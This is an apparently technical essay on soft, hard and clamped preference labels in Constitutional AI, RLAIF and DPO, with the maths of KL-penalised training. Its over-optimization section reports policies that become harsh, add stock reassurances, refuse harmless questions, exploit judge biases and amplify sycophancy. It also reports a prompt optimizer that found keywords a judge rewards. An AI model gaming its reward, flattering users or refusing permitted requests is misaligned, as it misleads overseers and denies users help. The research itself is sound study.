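The shares change during training, because pairs that the model already fits stop influencing its updates. Still, clamping to 40–60% cut the initial influence of the AI labels by more than half, and a developer could have achieved much the same effect by giving the AI pairs a lower weight. A preference model trained with less influence from harmlessness data would probably also reward harsh or preachy replies less, since users asking for help don't like them.

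Anthropic's next paper on the method bears on this, but doesn't resolve it. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, trained three 175-billion-parameter policies for 500 steps each. Their preference models used these data:

| Preference model | AI labels | Human helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harmlessness principles | 97,706, with reasoning, clamped to 40–60% | 97,706 |
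| "Good for humanity" principles, with helpfulness data | 97,706, binarized | 97,706 |
| "Good for humanity" principles only | 97,706, soft | none |

They clamped the first set to allow a more direct comparison with the 2022 paper, and cited that paper's results instead of testing the range again. They binarized the second set because the human labels were also binary.

The policy trained on binarized AI labels was about as helpful as the one trained on clamped labels and nearly as harmless, so hard AI labels don't always produce a bad policy. But the binarized labels came from a pretrained feedback model that wrote no reasoning, the prompts and principles were different, and nobody trained a policy on clamped labels in the same setup.

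The policy trained with soft labels and no human data peaked at around step 250 and then became evasive. Kundu and colleagues suspect this was because the preference model had no helpfulness data. If so, the balance between helpfulness data and other data matters a great deal, and soft labels are not enough to protect a policy from over-training.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A developer could test all three explanations using a single set of response pairs, reasoning traces and human labels. Two policies would serve as reference points, one trained on unclamped labels and one on labels clamped to 40–60%. Each of the others would change one thing relative to the unclamped setup:

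| Change to the unclamped setup | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Average many traces per pair and use the result without a clamp | False certainty on close pairs |
| Divide the preference model's scores by a constant during reinforcement learning | The size of the reward |
| Multiply the loss on AI-labeled pairs by 0.2 | The balance between AI and human labels |

If one of these changes makes the policy about as good as clamping does, it supports the explanation it was meant to test. More than one change could do this, since the explanations are compatible.

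The scores in the second row should shrink until their average gap on harmlessness pairs matches the clamped model's. This test takes the least work because it needs no new preference model. But shrinking the scores would also shrink the reward for helpfulness, so the policy could look milder only because it changed less overall.

The third row removes the other part of the clamped loss, the pull toward equal scores. Lowering a pair's loss weight alone doesn't change its best score gap if the model can fit that pair independently. The lower weight only matters where the two kinds of data compete for the same model parameters.

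Another useful control is to train preference models on AI labels alone, with and without clamping. If clamping still helps, the balance between human and AI data can't be the whole explanation.

The evaluators should compare policies that have moved equally far from the starting model, and rate harshness separately from helpfulness and harm. They shouldn't know which policy wrote which reply, because it is easy to see a reply as "more extreme" when one expects it to be. Reinforcement learning runs also differ by chance, so each setup would need several runs.

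### Later tests of softened labels

No study since 2022 seems to report such an experiment, or even a numerical comparison of clamping ranges for an AI judge's labels. The closest evidence comes from label smoothing in reward models, mostly with much milder settings.

*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences in simulated control tasks, replaced each label y with 0.9y + 0.05. A hard label of 1 becomes 0.95, which is correct for a rater who answers at random 10% of the time. On a simulated walking task with 500 queries to a teacher that made mistakes, this change produced marginal gains over five runs. A target of 0.95 still allows a reward gap of 2.94, about seven times the gap at 0.60, so this result provides little evidence about the 40–60% range.

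Smoothing did more for language-model reward models, including those in *GRAM*. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* recommends an adaptive margin more broadly than smoothing, because the margin helped with almost all preference data. When the researchers trained policies with no KL penalty, reward models that suppressed incorrect and ambiguous preferences made training more stable. This result links how labels are treated to how the policy behaves, which most studies of reward models don't check. But the researchers combined several techniques, so the improvement can't be attributed to smoothing alone.

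The reward model in *Command A* was trained on targets as high as 0.999 and still did well on benchmarks, so a reward model can rank responses accurately without a low ceiling. But Cohere used that target only for its most trusted pairs, while Bai and colleagues applied their ceiling to all of a single labeler's judgments.

### Labels in open reproductions

Open reproductions of Constitutional AI mostly avoid the question of clamping because they use hard labels. They also tend to skip the preference model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the pairs. DPO takes a response's log-probability under the policy, subtracts its log-probability under the starting model, and multiplies the result by a constant β to get an implicit reward. The standard loss assumes a hard label, so it always falls as the gap in implicit reward between the preferred and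 rejected responses widens. A target of 0.60 would also work in DPO, and the loss would then be lowest at a gap of 0.41.

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, reproduced the method with Llama 3-8B, using GPT-4o to pick the less harmful of two replies. GPT-4o gave no clear preference on 3% of the pairs, and Zhang dropped them. Soft labeling would have kept those pairs, with targets of about 0.5.

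One of the paper's examples closely resembles the wifi pair. A user asks about the most effective bank robbers. One reply declines because answering would take too much research, and the other says bank robbery is a serious crime that nobody should celebrate. GPT-4o preferred the evasive reply, and the data records that preference as certain.

After the model was trained on about 5,000 pairs, attacks designed to elicit harmful replies succeeded 42% of the time, down from 71%. Average helpfulness on MT-Bench fell from 6.05 to 5.46, and the model sometimes kept repeating friendly closing sentences. Zhang traced the repetition to emojis in the supervised training data, so hard labels were probably not the cause.

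Zhang's follow-up course project, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, used GPT-4o-mini to clean the training text. GPT-4o labeled the pairs at a temperature of 0, which gives rounded labels, and Zhang again excluded unclear verdicts. The training curves looked stable, but the project stopped before the planned tests of helpfulness and harmlessness on new prompts.

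Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, reproduced Constitutional AI using prompts from Anthropic's published preference data, as *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* describes. The resulting model, *Mistral 7B Constitutional AI*, was trained with DPO on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. A smaller project inspired by Hugging Face's, *contextual constitutional ai*, paired each initial response with its revision, so no judge compared them and there were no probabilities to soften or clamp.

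The published training statistics show how much the gaps can vary with hard labels:

| Model | Pairs ranked correctly | Average reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang's follow-up, Llama 3-8B, end of training | 67.6% | 0.38 |
| Hugging Face, Mistral 7B, evaluation set | 67.3% | 4.67 |

The two models rank responses about equally well, but one has gaps 12 times as large. Zhang trained for a single pass of 39 steps, which kept the average gap below 0.41, the goal a clamped target would have set. The two projects used different data, so the accuracies aren't strictly comparable.

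The larger gaps in Hugging Face's model didn't improve its predictions. Its loss on the evaluation set was 0.633. A model that ranked every pair the same way, but always with 67% confidence, would have a loss of 0.632 and gaps of only 0.72. Along with its large gaps on correctly ranked pairs, Hugging Face's model must have made some confident mistakes that raised its loss.

NVIDIA's tutorial for Mistral-7B stays closer to the 2022 method. It keeps the multiple-choice question and the separate reward model, and trains the policy with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in the original paper. This makes it a convenient starting point for the missing comparison of clamped, soft and hard labels, since all three can be used to train the same type of reward model.

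## How the targets shape the trained policy

How far reinforcement learning shifts the policy toward higher-scoring responses depends on the score gap and on the KL penalty. With a penalty of weight β, the usual objective is

expected reward − β × KL, where KL = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y)).

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives to response y, and π(y) is the probability under the trained policy.

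This objective has an exact solution. Moving a little probability onto a response y changes the objective by r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π₀(y)), plus a constant that is the same for every response. At the optimum this quantity must be equal for all responses, because otherwise moving probability toward the response with the higher value would still help. Solving for π gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

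where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. When we compare two responses, Z cancels, and the odds between them change by a factor of exp(gap / β). Only the ratio of the gap to β matters, so halving every score has the same effect as doubling β.

### From a mild label to a large change

Lee and colleagues write the objective slightly differently, as (1 − β) × reward − β × KL, with β = 0.05. The factor on the odds becomes exp(gap × 0.95 / 0.05), or exp(19 × gap). A label clamped to 0.60 has odds of 1.5 to 1, which gives a gap of 0.41 and a factor of 1.5 to the power 19, about 2,200.

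Suppose the starting model explains 1% of its refusals to requests like the wifi one, and every explained refusal outscores every flat refusal by the same gap. The optimal policy would then behave as follows:

| Target for (A) | Factor on the odds | Share of refusals with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 45 | 31% |
| 0.60 | 2,200 | 96% |
| 0.625 | 16,000 | 99.4% |
| 0.99 | about 10³⁸ | practically 100% |

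Even a clamped label is enough to reverse which of two responses the policy is more likely to give. In the usual objective, β would have to be 1 for the label to multiply the odds by only 1.5, as its value suggests.

The calculation combines the clamp from *Constitutional AI* with a KL setting that Google used with different models, and nobody has trained a model with that combination. It also describes an optimum, which training may not reach. In their earlier paper, Bai and colleagues set the penalty weight to 0.001, at which the same formula gives a factor of about 10¹⁷⁶. Their policies came nowhere near that. The KL typically stayed below 100, so the penalty stayed below 0.1, and they thought the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". The main limit on the policy was how long and how fast they trained it.

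*Constitutional AI* reused these hyperparameters, so its KL penalty was already small. That weakens the idea that clamping worked by shrinking rewards relative to the penalty. The idea is still possible, since a penalty of 0.1 is noticeable next to a reward gap of 0.41 but negligible next to one of 4.60.

Other experiments also depart from the ideal solution. In theory, a smaller penalty can never lower the optimal policy's reward. *SuperHF* (2023) reports RLHF runs at ten penalty weights, and the average reward was −2.86 with no penalty, −1.85 at a weight of 0.2 and −2.13 at 0.4. The low weights did badly because training became unstable. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares a new training algorithm with standard PPO and also varies the penalty weight. It found no consistent relationship between the final reward and the KL, which it attributes to noise in training.

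Within a single run, Bai and colleagues found that the reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL. They explain that for small changes to the policy, the reward changes linearly while the KL changes quadratically. If reward = a√KL, then the objective a√KL − β × KL is largest at √KL = a / (2β). Halving all the scores halves a, so the policy should end up with a quarter of the KL.

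### Normalized rewards

Many training setups normalize rewards by subtracting their running average and dividing by their standard deviation. Halving every score also halves the average and the standard deviation, so the normalized rewards stay the same. A developer who divides the preference model's scores by a constant to test whether reward size matters will therefore see no effect if the code normalizes them afterwards.

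Clamping would still matter with normalized rewards, because it shrinks the reward gaps from AI labels and leaves those from human helpfulness labels alone, while normalization divides both by the same number. It can change the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, or remove false certainty from close pairs, but it can't affect the policy by changing the overall size of the reward.

Normalizing the reward before subtracting the KL penalty removes the original scale of the scores, while subtracting the penalty first and normalizing the total preserves the balance between reward and penalty. When soft targets have taught the preference model that most replies are about equally good, the scores have a tiny standard deviation, and dividing by it during normalization magnifies the remaining differences, including noise.

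In their earlier paper, Bai and colleagues used the raw preference-model score as the reward. They wrote that there was "no good reason" for this beyond precedent, and expected that penalizing bad behavior more strongly might work better.

The scale of the scores can stop mattering in other ways too. Developers often adjust β during training to keep the KL near a chosen value, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes. Halving the scores then halves β and leaves the final policy the same. *DAPO* (2025), a training system for reasoning models, leaves out the KL term because such models have to move far from where they started. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so the policy has no preference model to exploit.

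### Over-optimization

The policies that Bai and colleagues over-trained became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy rejected the idea, explained why, and reassured the user of their worth.

A sentence like that might improve some replies, and the preference model probably learned a small bonus for warmth. The policy then learns to add warmth wherever that raises its score. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

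Anthropic had seen this before with human labels. Early policies in the previous project recommended therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness, because a reply like (B), "I can't answer that", scores very well on a harmful prompt and is easy to learn. In *SuperHF*, a model trained with no KL penalty answered nearly every hostile prompt with the same refusal about violating community standards. It gave the same refusal to someone who asked how an ice cream machine works.

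To detect over-optimization, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into two halves and trained a preference model on each. They trained policies against the first model and scored them with the second. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the second model gave lower scores than the first. The scores diverged less when the preference models were larger.

This check is less useful with AI labels because the same feedback model would label both halves of the data. If that model overrates long or flattering replies, both preference models will too. Their scores can then agree while quality falls, so a different judge is needed to find the labeler's errors.

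Several papers from 2026 check the policy with a judge other than the one used in training. They study rubric-based reinforcement learning, in which an AI judge scores each response against written criteria and the score is the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, on tasks that weren't in the training data. The two scores diverged in both the medical and the scientific setting. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the training judge with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. Requiring unanimity lowers the panel's score even without reward hacking, so the growth of the gap between the two scores during training is better evidence of reward hacking than its size.

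*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as

score = true reward + bias + noise,

where the bias covers things like a taste for long answers or flattery. Reward hacking is training that raises the bias term. For soft labels, the formula suggests that a labeler's average lean matters more than the scatter in its individual verdicts, because noise tends to cancel over many pairs while bias adds up.

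A small bias in the targets can have a large effect on the policy. Suppose a labeler gives replies that agree with the user a probability of 0.55 over equally good replies that correct the user. With Lee and colleagues' setting, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of agreeing by 45. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) finds that only pairs with one agreeing and one correcting reply can create this tilt, so a developer could look for it by checking the average target on those pairs. A written principle against sycophancy may not prevent it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers fitted a reward model to judgments that Gemma, a Google model, made according to Claude's constitution. The reward model rewarded sycophancy even though the constitution explicitly discourages it. The researchers then tried constraining the reward model so that it could not give positive weight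 to undesirable behaviors.

Optimization against a judge doesn't require reinforcement learning. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes an automatic prompt optimizer that found keywords the judge responded to. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports that the pass rate on 47 contract-analysis cases was 100% with the exploit, against 68.1% for a clean baseline, but cautions that Wahi's observations were not a controlled comparison.

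Collecting new comparisons from the current policy and retraining the preference model slows over-optimization, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gains shrink with each round. The comparisons also get harder. Bai and colleagues' preference model was 74% accurate on pairs from their original models and 67% on pairs from policies already trained with reinforcement learning.

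### Direct RLAIF

Direct RLAIF is Lee and colleagues' version without a preference model. Its reward is the labeler's average rating of a response, rescaled from 1–10 to between −1 and 1.

With the extra-small PaLM 2 as the labeler, the direct policy's summaries beat the starting model's in 74% of human comparisons, compared with 68% for a policy trained through a preference model on the same labeler's judgments. After a correction for length, the figures were 65% and 59%. The direct policy won 60% of head-to-head comparisons with the other policy. On helpful dialogue, the direct policy beat its starting model 66% of the time, even though the labeler and the starting model were the same checkpoint.

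The method limits rewards to between −1 and 1, so two responses can differ by at most 2, which corresponds to a preference probability of 0.88. The labeler can't produce a gap of 4.60, however confident it is. But the range is arbitrary, and whoever chooses it decides how much one rating point is worth. If the average ratings for the two wifi refusals are 7.9 and 7.7, the reward gap is 0.044, and at β = 0.05 the optimal policy's odds change by a factor of 2.3. With a range of −5 to 5, the same ratings would change the odds by a factor of 68.

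Direct RLAIF calls the labeler for every response the policy writes, which takes a lot of compute when the labeler is large. It also optimizes the policy directly against the labeler's judgments, which removes the preference model's errors but leaves the labeler's biases, which the policy can exploit.

### Training the policy on soft labels

Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses no preference model. Rearranging the solution above gives its implicit reward, β ln(π(y) / π₀(y)), which is the reward that would make the current policy optimal. Standard DPO minimizes −ln σ(h), where h is the implicit reward of (A) minus that of (B).

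Conservative DPO uses the preference model's soft-label loss, with a target p:

loss = −p ln σ(h) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(h)).

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* proposes an alternative. It replaces the probability of the preferred response by π(A)^p × π(B)^(1−p), a weighted geometric average of the two probabilities, and swaps the weights for the rejected response. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

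loss = −ln σ((2p − 1) h).

A target of 0.5 makes the loss constant, so the pair has no influence, and a target of 1 gives standard DPO. For the wifi pair, with a target of 0.625, the three losses push h toward (A) with these strengths:

| Current value of h | Standard DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.51 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.117 |
| 2 | 0.119 | −0.256 | 0.094 |

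For a pair labeled 0.51, conservative DPO and geometric averaging start with the same update. Conservative DPO stops when the policy's preference probability reaches 0.51 and pulls it back if it overshoots, while geometric averaging keeps widening the gap between the two responses. In geometric averaging, the label determines how much a pair counts but not how large the final preference should be.

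The researchers tested this with PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the policy and labels from PaLM 2 Large, read from token probabilities and averaged over both orders. On the standard datasets, most labels were between 0.95 and 1. They therefore built closer pairs by setting the preferred responses against new ones from PaLM 2 Large, and added a dataset of everyday plans, such as the steps for seeing a movie. The table shows how often each policy's response beat one written by PaLM 2 Large:

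| Method | Harmless dialogue | Plans | Plans, only labels below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.8% | 47.7% | 47.7% |
| Standard DPO, rounded labels | 75.4% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Conservative DPO | 75.0% | 76.0% | 68.6% |
| Geometric averaging | 77.7% | 85.5% | 86.9% |

Conservative DPO, the only method here that uses the label as a target, did worse than rounding the labels. The gap grew when all the labels were moderate. Against GPT-4's responses on the plans, conservative DPO won 35.7% of comparisons, while standard DPO won 66.2% and geometric averaging won 72.4%.

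Yet of these methods, conservative DPO was the best at predicting which of two responses the labeler would prefer. The researchers call this an objective mismatch. A policy that accurately reproduces the preference probabilities stays close to its training data. These policies always picked the most likely token, so if the most common kind of response in the data is mediocre, they will write mediocre responses. The researchers reproduced the effect in a toy problem with 100 possible actions.

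The main weakness of the experiment is that PaLM 2 Large both supplied the labels and judged the results. A method that moves the policy closer to that model's preferences will win more often even if the responses are no better, so a higher win rate could reflect either improvement or over-optimization. The 2022 finding that soft labels beat hard ones came from people reading responses from a policy trained through a preference model, so the two results may not conflict.

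*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes a related method that uses a weak model to label pairs for a stronger one. It multiplies each pair's loss by the weak model's confidence, so doubtful pairs contribute little but none are discarded. Like geometric averaging, this depends on confidence scores that distinguish reliable labels from doubtful ones. If a labeler gives every pair 0.99 after written reasoning, all the pairs get about the same weight.

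Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, assume that the soft label q itself may be wrong. Their method, DPO-PRO, trains against the worst probability within a certain distance of q, where a parameter ρ sets the distance:

- if the policy currently favors (A), the target is q − √(ρ q(1 − q)), or 0 if that is negative;
- if it favors (B), the target is q + √(ρ q(1 − q)), or 1 if that is larger than 1.

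For the wifi pair, with q = 0.625 and ρ = 0.03, a policy that favors (A) gets a target of 0.54, and the best gap falls from 0.51 to 0.16. With ρ = 0.1, a policy that favors (A) gets a target of 0.47, which pushes it back toward (B), and a policy that favors (B) gets 0.78, which pushes it back toward (A), so the gap settles at 0. A label of 0.99 drops only to 0.97 with ρ = 0.03, and a hard label doesn't change. The method therefore mainly softens labels that are already uncertain and does little to correct overconfident ones, which is the problem clamping addresses.

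On UltraFeedback, a dataset of preference pairs, Kim and colleagues took soft labels from a reward model and flipped a share of them. GPT-4o-mini then judged the policies' responses against the dataset's preferred ones:

| Method | No flips | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 41.7% | 33.3% | 29.0% |
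| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% |

DPO-PRO won only when 60% of the labels were wrong, which turns a true preference of 0.90 into 0.42. Noise that heavy favors a method that learns less from its labels.

DPO-PRO did better on a second task, in which the model wrote rules for choosing which 210 of 2,100 mothers in a health program should get a phone call each week. The soft labels were the shares of an AI judge's 10 verdicts that favored each rule. When scored against goals that people had written, every version of DPO-PRO beat standard DPO, and the best scored 5,797 to standard DPO's 5,465. Win rates from an AI judge were mixed.

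### Accuracy and the finished policy

Lee and colleagues' comparison of two labeling prompts is the most direct test of whether better labels make better policies. The more accurate labels gave the less accurate preference model, but evaluators preferred the resulting policy 59% of the time. The table adds the policies trained on the extra-small labeler's verdicts and on human labels. The last column is the share of human comparisons each policy won against the starting model:

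| Source of the labels | Accuracy of the labels | Accuracy of the preference model | Policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large, short prompt | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% |
| PaLM 2 Large, detailed prompt with reasoning | 78.0% | 74.2% | 67% |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small, detailed prompt with reasoning | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% |
| Human raters | not applicable | 79.3% | 73% |

A developer who chose between the first two prompts by testing the preference models would have picked the wrong one.

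The third row is even less consistent with the idea that accuracy predicts win rate, though the win rates come from different rating sessions. In the main experiment, a policy trained on the same kind of labels as the second row had a win rate of 71%, not 67%, so a difference of a few points may mean little. Lee and colleagues also chose each policy's final checkpoint partly by using an AI judge and partly by reading a dozen examples, which adds more random variation.

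In their comparisons of human and AI feedback, too, more accurate preference models did not produce better policies. The preference models trained on human labels were more accurate on all three tasks, by 2.4 to 8.2 percentage points, partly because the test labels came from the same source as their training data. Yet evaluators preferred the two kinds of policy about equally on summaries and helpful dialogue. On harmless dialogue, they rated 88% of the AI-feedback policy's responses harmless, against 76% for the human-feedback policy.

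The preference model's accuracy doesn't reflect the size of the score gaps. It is also measured on test pairs from models that existed before reinforcement learning, while the preference model's mistakes matter most on the responses the policy learns to write later.

Low accuracy can still show that a labeler doesn't understand the task, but choosing between soft, hard and clamped labels requires comparing policies. A developer can start with rejection sampling, which takes less compute than full reinforcement learning. The starting model writes N responses and the preference model picks the best. Bai and colleagues observed that the early part of training behaves much like this. A developer could do this with each candidate preference model and have people compare the winning responses. The KL divergence from the starting model is at most ln N, or 2.8 for 16 responses, so this test won't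 catch stock phrases that appear only after the policy has moved much further.
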